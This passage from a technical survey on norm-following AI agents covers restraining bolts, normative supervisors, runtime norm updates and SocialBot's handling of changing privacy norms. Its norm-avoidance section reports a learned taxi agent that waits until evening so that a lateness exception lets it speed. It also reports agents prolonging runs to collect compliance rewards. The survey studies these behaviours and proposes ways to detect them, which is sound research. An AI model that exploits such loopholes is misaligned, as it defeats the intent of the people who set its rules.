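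The explanation depends on a correct list of conflicts, and the paper's example contains a mistake. One of its plans achieves both goals but stops the water supply while a norm forbids this. Shams and colleagues explain the violation by a conflict between that norm and the hospital goal, and show that preferring the norm to the goal changes the best plan. But the hospital needs water, so a ban on stopping the supply cannot hinder it, and by their own definitions the two do not conflict. The agent would therefore give the wrong reason for the violation, because the norm really conflicts with another norm that requires the agent to stop the water after it detects contamination.

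The shopping robot of Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues can explain why it left the watch behind by evaluating the rules on the trace of the alternative plan. It therefore needs no list of conflicts, and its explanation is correct as long as the formulas and the model of the shop are correct.

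## Training an agent to follow norms without a model of its world

All the planners so far need a model of what each action can lead to and, if the world is uncertain, how likely each result is. A taxi in an unfamiliar city lacks this model, but it can learn from experience. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It uses these rewards to improve its policy, aiming to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less.

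The methods below mostly use *Q-learning*. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward it received plus the best estimate for the next state. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. However, the agent learns the penalty for breaking a norm by breaking it, so it is best to train it in a simulation.

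### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, turn temporal formulas into extra rewards. They take the name from a device in Star Wars that limits what a droid can do. In their example, a robot at a party learns to serve drinks and snacks. Its owner wants everyone to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The robot's own sensors do not tell it who people are, how old they are or what they have already received. The bolt is a separate component that has these facts, and it works as follows:

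1. An automaton for each LTLf formula reads the facts at every step.
2. The agent receives an extra reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula.
3. The agent also observes the automaton's current position, so it can act differently once a guest has been served.

De Giacomo and colleagues show that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem on the product of the world and the automata. Q-learning can find the policy with the highest total reward, but that policy may break the rules. If the reward for serving a guest a third drink is larger than the bolt's reward for obeying the rule, the best policy is to serve it. They leave open how large the extra rewards should be.

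Conditional norms cause a subtler problem, because an agent complies with them whenever they do not apply. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that agents prolonged their runs to keep collecting the reward for compliance. In one example, a travelling merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, with a discount factor of 0.9. The restraining bolt gives it r points per step for obeying G(at_tree → ¬extract). They calculate that no value of r works, because r must be above 103.1 for the merchant to leave the tree alone, but below 60.0 for it to go to market instead of sitting in a dangerous area collecting r.

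The figure of 103.1 holds if the merchant loses r only at the step when it cuts the tree. But the automaton for a G formula never leaves the violation state, so the merchant would lose r at every step for the rest of the trip, and any r above 22.0 would protect the tree. The method would still fail, because on the same figures, once r is above 21.6, the merchant gains by lingering in the dangerous area before moving on.

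Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the scheme. Their *normative restraining bolt* uses formulas that describe violations, such as F(at_tree ∧ extract), and subtracts points when one becomes true. When no norm applies, the agent gets no extra points for waiting. After a violation, the automaton goes back to an earlier position, so the agent loses points again if it commits a second violation.

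Separate penalties also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, the merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attack. It hands over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it cannot avoid, and goes around the second. Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error, so other penalties or another map might not produce the same behaviour.

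### Computing the penalties

The 2025 version, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, replaces trial and error with an algorithm. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective with its own Q-function. The designer only has to rank the norms. The algorithm finds every policy that is optimal under some set of penalties, picks the one that best respects the ranking, and uses a linear program to find the smallest penalties that make the agent prefer that policy.

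They prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties minimizes the expected discounted number of violations of the top norm, then, among the policies that achieve that minimum, does the same for the next norm, and so on. In one test, the top norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and the lower one requires it to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through one such area. With the lower norm alone, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. With both, it crosses the area it cannot avoid and skips the other, although the route through it offers more resources.

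The penalties come out at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the sunset norm is more important. The sunset penalty can be smaller because the profit from selling goods already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market, so the penalty only has to supply the remaining incentive. The penalties therefore don't measure how much each norm matters.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Computing the penalties for these two norms took about two and a half hours on a small map, and in the worst case the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. The computation is also a form of value iteration, which requires transition probabilities, so whoever sets the penalties this way needs a model even though the agent can then learn without one.

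### Filtering actions with a supervisor

A *normative supervisor* represents norms in defeasible deontic logic and runs a theorem prover at every step. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes one that removes every action the prover shows to be forbidden and lets the agent choose among the rest. If every action is removed, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates and lets the agent choose among those that violate the least.

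This guarantees that the agent never takes an action that is provably forbidden in the current state while a compliant one is available, but it does not make the agent look ahead. In Neufeld's example, a car is driving on a road that runs through private property. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary and it has to turn back, although it could have taken another route from the start.

### Putting compliance before reward

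The same theorem prover can be used to train the agent instead of restricting it. In *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, the agent learns one Q-function for its task and another for compliance, with a compliance penalty of −1 whenever the prover shows that the chosen action was forbidden. The agent then picks the action with the highest task value from those with the highest compliance value. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are most compliant, so it needs no tuning.

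Neufeld tested both methods on a small Pac-Man game in which eating the ghost earns 200 points but violates a duty to be benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Compliance training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
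| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With the supervisor alone, Pac-Man played very badly because the supervisor kept blocking moves that the learned policy relied on. With training alone, Pac-Man still ate one ghost in every seven games. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Neufeld came to the same view after testing many more sets of norms in a 2023 thesis.

In a larger maze, the agent that gave compliance strict priority stayed where it started, because it could not violate any norms there. A version that used a weighted sum of the two Q-functions played normally and ate few ghosts.

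The 2022 method could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a car at a school crossing must stop, and must sound its horn if it doesn't stop. It can stop, sound the horn or drive on in silence, but only one at a time. The prover uses strict rules to conclude from the duty to stop that the other two actions are forbidden, and this conclusion overrides the defeasible duty to sound the horn. The car gets −1 whether it sounds the horn or drives on in silence, so it has no reason to prefer the horn. Neufeld suggested penalties that grow with how much of the norm system an action violates, and the 2023 thesis includes a version that counts violations.

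Neufeld also noticed that the method does not penalize an agent for violating an overridden norm. This is right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but the method also applies no penalty when the agent's own actions created the emergency.

### A taxi judged by arguments

Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, keeps the two Q-functions but replaces the theorem prover with a debate among stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police. Each stakeholder is modeled by an avatar, which contains arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Norms are also represented as arguments.

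Suppose a taxi stops on the road next to an almost empty car park, and the norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar attacks the norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi, and the police avatar attacks this exception by arguing that there is parking nearby. As in Shams and colleagues' debates about plans, an argument fails if an accepted argument attacks it. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so it is accepted and the taxi exception fails. The norm therefore stands, and the taxi receives −1.

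If the arguments reach a deadlock, a ranking of the stakeholders can break it. If the ranking doesn't break it, the judge treats the norm as not applying, which favors the agent.

The avatars judge the state that an action led to, and the agent learns to predict these judgements, so it no longer needs the avatars after training. The company can then keep its arguments private, and investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident. But without a supervisor, nothing stops the taxi from acting on a bad prediction.

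The thesis compares two rules for choosing an action. The *lexicographic* rule is the one from norm-guided reinforcement learning, with compliance first and the task second. The *relaxed* rule also considers actions whose compliance value is within a tolerance δ of the best. Take these three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

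The lexicographic rule picks a. With δ = 0.3, the relaxed rule picks c. The tolerance also keeps the agent from discarding a good action because of a tiny error in a learned value.

Alcaraz tested both rules on a 10 × 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls, where the taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building for 100 points. Each step costs 1 point, or half a point if the taxi drives fast. One passenger waits on the road. Another can be picked up at a parking spot, which costs 5 points. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, speed or stop on the road, though the last two norms have exceptions. After two million training steps, the agents behaved as follows:

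| Environment | Difference | Lexicographic rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | None | 77 of a possible 79 points, no violations | Same |
| Taxi-B | No cost per step before pickup, up to 50 points for the pickup | 140.5 of a possible 140.5 points, no violations | Same |
| Taxi-C | Speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | Complies | Complies |
| Taxi-D | A pavement tile offers a shortcut | Does not take it | Takes it: one violation, higher reward |

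In Taxi-A, the agents lost two points because they could not observe exactly when morning turned into day, which affects whether they may stop on the road. In Taxi-B, the average reward fell early in training as violations fell. The taxi first found the passenger on the road, then learned not to stop there, and took a while to find the other passenger.

These results show that the design works on a small map, but the only comparison is between its own two selection rules, whose results differ only in Taxi-D. The tolerance there was 1, which the thesis describes as allowing one violation. But the tolerance applies anew at every decision, so a taxi that has already committed one violation may commit another, with no limit per trip.

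### Waiting for the evening

In Taxi-B, one exception allows the taxi to speed in the evening if it has a passenger, because it then counts as late. The taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger and then drove fast, a form of norm avoidance that nobody had intended.

The taxi gained 4.5 points by making itself late, since waiting carried no penalty in Taxi-B. It gets 45 points for the pickup at the parking spot and 100 for the delivery. A total of 140.5 is consistent with a trip of nine fast steps that each lose half a point. The same trip at the legal speed would score 136.

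A designer who checks only for violations will find none. Logging separately whether the taxi complied and whether an exception applied would reveal nine steps of speeding, all of them excused. This doesn't prove that the taxi waited for evening so that it could speed, since the exception exists to be used. To test that, the designer can delete the exception and retrain the taxi. If it no longer waits for evening, that was why it had been waiting.

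Alcaraz gives two more examples. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people apparently adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed outside. In a version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts except in self-defence next to an orange one, the player gains by seeking out orange ghosts. Alcaraz argues against relying only on designers to write better norms, because flaws in computer systems have often gone unnoticed, and because an artificial agent has no right to exploit a loophole, whereas a person may adopt a dog for any reason.

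The thesis defines norm avoidance for single steps. The agent does something that a norm would forbid if no exception applied, and it lacks a good excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent could not have reached a goal while complying with the norm.
- The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and every compliant path there would have triggered it.

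The printed definition requires both conditions. But an agent that triggered the exception itself can never meet the first, so the second could never excuse it. The explanation after the definition does allow an agent to trigger an exception for the sake of another legitimate task, which suggests that meeting either condition should be enough. The taxi meets neither, since it could have picked up the passenger earlier and driven slowly.

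To test mitigations, Alcaraz built small environments that differ in whether the agent or something else triggers the exception, whether the agent can reach the goal while fully complying, and whether a second goal forces the agent to trigger the exception on its way, as with the person who wanted a dog anyway.

The mitigations give the agent more than a count of violations. It receives separate signals when it fails to comply, when an exception is in force and when it reaches a goal, and it can learn a Q-function for each. No single signal is enough. If the agent minimizes non-compliance even when an exception applies, the taxi will drive slowly in Taxi-B, but also when a passenger really is late. If it avoids triggering exceptions, it may give up the second goal. The goal signal is meant to distinguish these cases, but it requires the designer to list every legitimate goal in advance.

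### Would a planner do the same?

A planner with a full model would also wait for evening, because both trips comply with G(fast → late) and waiting scores 4.5 points more. The learning agent discovers this only if it is without a passenger near evening often enough during training, while a planner that searches for the best policy finds it the first time it plans. The earthquake agent that had no reason to test the water also planned with a full model.

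A model makes avoidance easier to detect. Both excuses depend on whether another compliant path exists. A planner can check this by searching the model, but a learning agent that has never found such a path cannot tell whether one exists. With a model, the designer can also delete the exception and compute a new plan without retraining.

It is sometimes acceptable for an agent to avoid a norm's trigger. The merchant who stays out of dangerous areas never has to hand over its goods to bandits, which is the intended result of that contrary-to-duty norm. Avoidance is a problem when the trigger is something the agent ought to do or find out. A cleaning robot with the norm G(sees_spill → F clean) can save itself work by staying out of the kitchen. Staying out does not help under G roomsClean, because that norm depends on the state of the floor and not on what the robot has seen.

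## Adding a norm to a running agent

The agents described so far received their norms before they began to plan or train. A search-and-rescue robot might not get its norms that early, because each emergency brings together a different team. One team lets the robot clear rubble alone, and another requires a person to supervise it. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) gives this example and argues that nobody can program a robot in advance for every combination of rules it might meet.

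*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) says that such an agent must identify the norms, decide whether to adopt them, act on them, watch for violations and respond to any that occur. Both papers deal with acting on the norms and assume that the agent has already decided to comply.

### A layer around the agent's decisions

Suppose a rescue team requires each robot to tell the other searchers that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another one. The team could give the robot a new goal, "inform the others", but most agent programming languages would let the robot pursue that goal long after it had left the room. The team could also add a new rule, "after surveying a room, send a message", but the robot may follow its existing rule for moving on instead.

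Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore leave the robot's decision-making as it is and put the norms in a layer around it. The decision-making proposes actions, and the layer blocks those that a norm forbids and inserts others that a norm requires. The team's norm is:

G(surveyed → (send before leave))

Here "surveyed" means that the robot is in a room it has surveyed, "send" and "leave" mean that it has just done those things, and "a before b" means that b does not happen until a has happened at an earlier step. The layer uses an equivalent set of four rules, with an extra proposition w for "still waiting for the message":

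- surveyed → ¬leave
- surveyed → (w ∨ send)
- w → X ¬leave
- w → X(w ∨ send)

Rules of this kind make up the *next-fragment* of LTL. They refer only to the current step and the next one, so the layer can check them one transition at a time. The fragment excludes the operator "eventually". In these papers, the right-hand side of a rule can require or forbid only actions, so a rule cannot express a duty to bring about a state, such as a clean room.

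The 2015 version chooses an action as follows:

1. If the decision-making proposes actions that comply with every norm, the agent takes one of them.
2. Otherwise, the agent takes any other action that it can perform and that complies.

Waiting is always possible. If even waiting would violate a norm, the agent stops.

When the robot has surveyed a room and its decision-making proposes only leaving, the layer blocks this. Step 2 then allows the robot either to send the message, after which it may leave, or to wait, possibly forever. The 2013 version inserted only actions named in a norm, so the robot would have sent the message. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues dropped this restriction because an agent can get stuck if its norms forbid everything it proposes and name no alternative.

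The formula is also stricter than the English rule. Suppose the robot finishes its survey at step 1, sends the message at step 2, clears some rubble at step 3 and leaves at step 4. At step 3 it is still in a surveyed room, so the formula requires another message before it leaves. The robot doesn't send one, so it violates the norm. A trigger that is true only at the step when the survey finishes would solve this.

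### Strong norm compliance

An agent that stops whenever it would otherwise violate a norm never takes a forbidden action. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this *weak* compliance and give an example of why it is not enough. A care robot has one norm from a patient's family and one from the physician:

- family → X leave: when the family comes in, leave the room immediately.
- request → X hold: when the physician asks, hold a device immediately.

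If the family comes in just as the physician asks for help, the robot cannot follow both their norms. It stops, which is weakly compliant, but the family and the physician would each say it broke their norm.

*Strong norm compliance* is a condition on infinite traces. The agent must have at least one trace, and every step of every trace must satisfy the norms. A forced stop counts as a violation, but waiting is acceptable unless a norm forbids it. The care robot is not strongly compliant if the two triggers can occur at the same time.

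Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it never reaches a state of conflict. In such a state, every way of continuing would require two actions at once, an action that another norm forbids, or an action that the agent cannot perform. They also identify three kinds of norm set that guarantee strong compliance:

- The set contains only prohibitions of the form c → X ¬a. The agent can always wait.
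- It contains only duties of the form c → X a, the agent can perform a whenever c holds, and no two of the conditions can hold together.
- It contains only norms of the form c → (a before b). Again the agent can wait.

The care robot's norms fail the second test because both conditions can be true at once. Changing the physician's norm to (request ∧ ¬family) → X hold would restore the guarantee, provided the robot can always leave and can always hold the device. The change also gives the family's norm priority over the physician's, a choice that somebody has to make.

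These guarantees do not hold for every addition. A safe set of duties and a safe set of prohibitions may be unsafe together, since a duty can require an action that a prohibition forbids. The third guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent with the norms "a before b" and "b before a" complies strongly by never doing either.

A satisfiability check cannot replace these conditions. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues show that a set of norms, together with constraints such as one action per step, is satisfiable exactly when *some* agent in *some* world would be strongly compliant. The care robot's norms pass this check because in some worlds the family never arrives at the wrong moment.

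The layer uses only the current state. This keeps it fast, but it can lead the agent into an avoidable conflict that a planner could predict. This happened with the agent that cancelled an order before it had approval for the refund.

### Testing a norm before imposing it

Whoever writes a new norm can look ahead too. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, start from a model of what the agents are physically able to do, add a set of norms and check what the agents can still achieve. They call the addition a *normative update*. Each norm has a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The library's norm would be:

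(borrow, O(return), due, fine)

The update adds "fine" to every state in which a reader violates the norm. The designer can also declare a norm unbreakable, and the update then deletes every path that violates it. Alechina and colleagues evaluate norms on paths rather than single states because whether a state is a violation depends on what happened before it. For example, passing the due date without returning a book is a violation only if the reader had borrowed it.

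(As printed, their definition recognises a violation only if the condition and the deadline occur at the same step, because its "since" operator also covers the current step. Applying that operator one step earlier gives the meaning they describe.)

Their logic CTLS adds a limit on sanctions to the "on some path" of CTL. Suppose a reader has just borrowed a book that takes five steps to read. It is due in three steps, and once returned it goes to somebody else for good. The library can then check three formulas:

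| Formula | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| E≤0 F finished | The reader can finish the book without a fine | False |
| E≤fine F finished | The reader can finish it with at most one fine | True |
| E≤fine G ¬return | The reader can keep it forever for at most one fine | True |

The first verdict suggests that the loan period is too short. The third reveals a loophole, which exists because the obligation lapses once the reader has violated it. The limit applies to the whole path, so a fine after the reader has finished the book also counts.

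A second logic, ATLS, expresses what a group of agents can bring about with at most a given number of sanctions, whatever the other agents do. Checking a formula after a normative update is PSPACE-complete for a single agent, and Alechina and colleagues show that it is in PSPACE for several agents. Checking an ordinary CTL formula takes only polynomial time.

### Does a new norm look back?

Suppose the library adopts its norm while a book is already out. A reader borrowed it at step 1, it is due at step 4, and the reader still has it. What the reader owes depends on where the evaluation of G(borrow → (¬due U return)) begins:

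| Evaluation begins | Norm adopted at step 3 | Norm adopted at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first step of the trace | Return the book by step 4 | Already violated |
| At the step of adoption | No duty | No duty |

In the first row's case, the planner runs the new automaton over the recorded history before using it. In the second, it starts the automaton in its initial state.

*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2023) takes the approach in the second row. The agent must satisfy its original duties on the whole trace, but a new duty only on the part after that duty arrives. This is fair to the agent, which could not have complied with a norm that did not yet exist. However, it also releases the reader from returning the book, because "borrow" happened before the norm arrived.

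A different trigger solves the problem without evaluating past steps. If the norm is G(on_loan → (¬due U return)), the trigger on_loan is still true when the norm is adopted. If that happens at step 3, the reader must return the book by step 4; if it happens at step 5, the reader need only return it eventually, because the due date has passed. A lasting trigger caused trouble for the rescue robot because the robot was still in the surveyed room after sending its message, whereas returning the book ends the loan.

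Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021), in *Live Synthesis*, study the related case where a new specification replaces the old one while a controller is running. The new controller must fulfill any obligations the old specification triggered before the switch, such as answering a pending request, but the old specification triggers no new ones afterward. A standing prohibition therefore ends at the switch unless the new specification repeats it.

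The two specifications can clash over events from before the switch. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a program that shares a resource among several clients. If a client asked for access before the switch and is still waiting, the old specification requires the program to grant it. The new specification forbids grants that nobody requested, and the earlier request does not count because evaluation starts at the switch, so no controller can satisfy both. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested nine changes to a robot's tasks, all of which could take effect at any moment. Of twelve changes to other kinds of system, four could take effect only at some moments. If pending requests prevent a switch, the operator can wait for them to clear.

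### The cost of a fifth norm

If a planner combines its model with an automaton for each norm, adding a norm can multiply the number of states. With 1,000 world states and four norms whose automata have three positions each, the product has up to 1,000 × 3⁴ = 81,000 states. A fifth norm of the same kind raises this maximum to 243,000.

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, the fifth norm also doubles the versions of each action from 16 to 32. With ten ordinary actions, the number of state–action pairs can rise from about 13 million to about 78 million. A norm that only forbids a kind of state needs no automaton, so adding such a norm keeps the product at 81,000 states.

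*Full replanning* solves the larger problem from the agent's current state. Zhu and De Giacomo reuse some of the earlier work by keeping the automaton for the original duties, running it over the history to find its current position, and combining it with an automaton for the new duty. Finding a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete with or without the additions, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas.

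The same bound holds for live synthesis. Accounting for unfinished duties added little to the running time in practice. In the slowest test, building the new controller took 16.3 seconds when ignoring these duties and 17.2 seconds when accounting for them.

*Repair* starts from the current plan and checks it against the new norm alone. For a policy, the planner combines the states that the policy can reach with one three-position automaton, and it doesn't have to consider alternative actions. If the policy was optimal and never violates the new norm, the planner can stop, because an extra norm cannot improve any policy's score and the current policy is therefore still optimal.

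If the policy does violate the new norm, a small repair may give a poor result. Suppose a robot plans to vacuum the nursery at steps 1–2, the kitchen at steps 3–4 and the dining room at steps 5–6. A new norm forbids vacuuming the nursery while the child sleeps, and the child will sleep until the end of step 4. If the robot repairs the plan by postponing everything, it finishes at step 10. If it replans, it does the nursery last and still finishes at step 6. A sensible compromise is to repair first, so the robot has a compliant plan to follow, and replan in the background. If the new norm makes full compliance impossible, neither method helps, and the planner has to weigh the norms against each other.

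Replanning can also show that the agent should refuse a new duty. Zhu and De Giacomo give their agents *rights*, which are tasks that the agent must remain able to do but need not do. A cleaning robot has the duty to clean room A and the right to recharge. On its way to A, it receives a duty to clean room B. It could clean both rooms but would then have too little battery to reach the charging station, so it refuses the new duty. In another case it accepts room C, because one of the two ways around a circular hallway keeps the charging station within reach. A layer that looks only one step ahead would not detect that cleaning room B conflicts with the right to recharge.

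### Norms that change with circumstances

Some changes to norms are predictable, such as having different rules for peacetime and wartime. *Normative Multiagent Systems* describes *dynamic normative systems* for handling them. These have a set of normative states, a function that gives the forbidden joint actions for each combination of world state and normative state, and another that updates the normative state as the world changes. A *static* system has only one normative state, so it always forbids the same actions in a given world state.

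In the paper's example, a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers both keep asking for items. When both are waiting, a static system can forbid serving one particular consumer, who then never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may serve the same consumer forever. A dynamic system can record whose turn it is and forbid serving the other, so that both get their goods.

The extra expressiveness makes computation harder. In the worst case, an objective written in CTL requires exponentially many normative states, and the planner has to combine all of them with the states of the world. Deciding whether a suitable normative system exists is EXPTIME-complete, compared with NP-complete for static systems.

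Designers still have to define every normative state in advance. Taking turns is one fixed norm that depends on history, so this approach does not prepare an agent for a norm its designers never considered.

A newcomer's own actions can help it identify the norms. Suppose a new consumer knows that the producer either serves everyone in a fixed rotation or keeps a first-come, first-served queue. If all the consumers are always asking for goods, the two systems look the same. A newcomer that can cancel a request and submit it again can tell them apart, because in a queue it loses its place. Checking whether a newcomer will recognise the norms however it behaves takes polynomial time, while checking whether it has at least one way to recognise them is PSPACE-complete.

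### Changing which actions are available

Two sets of logics from 2026 describe changes to what agents can do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that grant and revoke actions. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient, Bob. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction around a circle of three places, the salon, a warm balcony and Bob's room. One robot can go left or right and the other only left, so from the salon they have to cross the balcony, although the tank should not get warm. Granting the second robot the action "right" lets them reach Bob in one step. Revoking "left" from the first robot everywhere outside Bob's room then stops them from visiting the balcony on the way.

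Revoking an action turns a norm into a hard constraint. Galimullin and colleagues also require every agent to have at least one action in each state. If an update would remove all of an agent's actions in a state, the agent keeps all of them in that state, so revoking both of the first robot's moves would have no effect.

Checking whether a formula holds after given updates is P-complete, as it is for ATL. Finding an update of limited size that makes a formula true is NP-complete. An extended version covers what the robots know. For example, if an administrator grants a move only in the salon and tells both robots so, they learn whether they are in the salon.

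These updates apply to the whole model at once. In *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026), the changes respond to what an agent does. At each step, one player permanently removes transitions from the model, up to a cost limit, and then a traveller moves. For example, a security engineer with a cost limit of 2 per step has a strategy to close every route to an administration module before a user gets there, and which route to close first depends on where the user is. A second player can add transitions, such as a way out of an error page, but adding one does not make the user take it.

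Checking a formula is PSPACE-complete when there is only one of the two players. Catta and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough to check formulas of the full logic, which has both players.

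## Overriding and withdrawing norms

People usually change a rule by adding exceptions or later saying something incompatible with it, rather than deleting it, and they expect others to work out what now applies. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine a user called Karli who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. Read literally, the later statements contradict the first, which she never withdraws.

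### Norms as frames

Olson and colleagues store each statement as a *norm frame* with a time stamp and three parts:

- The *context* lists the facts that must be true for the norm to apply, such as that Karli has a husband.
- The *behaviour* describes a kind of act, such as revealing one of Karli's prescriptions to him.
- The *evaluation* is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

One behaviour is narrower than another if every act of the first kind is also an act of the second kind. Telling the husband about a prescription is narrower than sharing medical records, provided the agent knows that prescriptions are medical records. Two frames with incompatible evaluations conflict wherever both contexts hold and their behaviours overlap:

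| Conflict | Behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The same | "Do not share my medical records" and "You may share my medical records" |
| Indirect | One is narrower | "Do not share my medical records" and "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither is narrower | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" |

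The agent also needs a default for acts nobody has mentioned. *Prohibitive closure* treats an act as forbidden unless the agent can show that it is permitted. *Permissive closure* treats an act as permitted unless the agent can show that it is forbidden, which amounts to weak permission. Olson and colleagues recommend the prohibitive default for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and the permissive one for simple acts such as walking or sitting.

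The agent uses the norms only to check whether a plan it has already chosen for other reasons is permissible. The norm "You must share my health conditions with my children" therefore permits the agent to answer if the children ask, but gives it no reason to contact them.

### Which statement prevails

A permission defeats a prohibition only if the permission came later and covers the same acts or fewer. In every other conflict, the prohibition prevails wherever the two overlap. (The paper's printed definition of when one norm "subsumes" another has the direction reversed, but its proofs use the sense given here.)

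The table applies these rules under prohibitive closure. The first three statements are the ones above, and the rest combine examples from later in the paper.

| | Karli says | Prescriptions to husband | Health conditions to children | Prescriptions to mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not share my medical records | No | No | No |
| 2 | You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking | Yes | No | No |
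| 3 | You must share my health conditions with my children | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Do not share my medical records | No | No | No |
| 5 | You may share my medical records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | You may share my medical records | No | Yes | Yes |

Statement 4 repeats statement 1, but it also cancels the two permissions between them. Statement 7 repeats statement 5 but does not cancel statement 6. A general prohibition cancels every earlier permission it covers, while a general permission leaves narrower prohibitions in place. If Karli wants her husband to know again, she has to mention him. This asymmetry suits private information, because wrongly withholding it usually does less harm than wrongly disclosing it, but it would be a poor rule for an agent answering a paramedic's questions about allergies.

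In an intersecting conflict, the order of the norms makes no difference. The agent may share Karli's records except when doing so would upset her husband, regardless of which norm she stated first.

The rules judge how narrow a norm is by its behaviour alone, ignoring its context. Suppose Karli says, "While I am in hospital, do not share my medical records," and later, "You may share my medical records." Both frames describe the same behaviour, so the later one prevails even in hospital. Had she first said, "Do not share my hospital records," that narrower prohibition would have remained in force, a difference few people would expect.

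### When the two defaults disagree

Olson and colleagues prove their results for prohibitive closure and say that they also hold for permissive closure once someone has stated a norm. As worded, though, the permissive version lets a later, narrower permission defeat a prohibition even for acts the permission doesn't cover. For example, permission to tell the husband about prescriptions would lift the ban on sharing any medical record with anyone.

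Even with that condition added, the defaults can disagree about an act that explicit norms cover. Suppose Karli makes four statements in this order:

1. Do not share my medical records.
2. Do not message my husband.
3. You may share my prescriptions.
4. You may send my husband short messages.

The agent is considering a short message telling Karli's husband what she has been prescribed. Under permissive closure, statement 3 defeats statement 1 and statement 4 defeats statement 2, so no prohibition is left and the message is permitted. Under prohibitive closure, the agent needs one permission that survives both prohibitions. Statement 2 defeats statement 3 and statement 1 defeats statement 4, because the statements in each pair merely intersect, so the message is forbidden. The permissive answer seems closer to what Karli meant, since she made an exception to each ban and the message falls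 under both.

### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues built the prohibitive version into SocialBot, a dialogue agent that people use through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what they like and who may know, and ask it about one another. Before it answers, its planner checks that the owner of the information believes sharing it is permissible. If the check fails, SocialBot replies that it can't say.

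Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, each with two preferences, two norms and one question. It answered every question correctly. They compare this with random guessing among five possible answers, which is a weak baseline for a program that follows fixed rules. The result is good evidence that the software parses these sentences and applies the rules as designed.

The evidence that the rules match what people mean is much weaker, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. In one dialogue, a user called Plato likes juice and soda. He says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." The expected reply to Socrates is "I can't say," since the two statements only intersect. But Plato could easily have meant the second as an exception to the first. To find out, the researchers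 would have to ask users what they meant, and the team is now collecting conversations with real users.

The test covers one kind of action, sharing preferences, and a restricted range of English sentences. No dialogue has more than two norms, so disagreements like the one over Karli's message could not arise. SocialBot consults only one person's norms at a time. If Karli permits SocialBot to share a fact about her marriage and her husband forbids it, the method has no way to weigh her norm against his.

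The frames have no temporal operators either. Karli can give the instruction "Tell my children once I have told my husband" only if the agent's knowledge base records that she has told him. A deadline would have no effect, because an obligation never makes this agent act.

### Is the book still owed?

Karli can override a statement but cannot withdraw it. Suppose she wants to end her husband's permission and says, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." If she later permits sharing all her records, the prohibition will still apply to him. If she could withdraw his permission instead, no norm about him would remain, and the later permission would include him.

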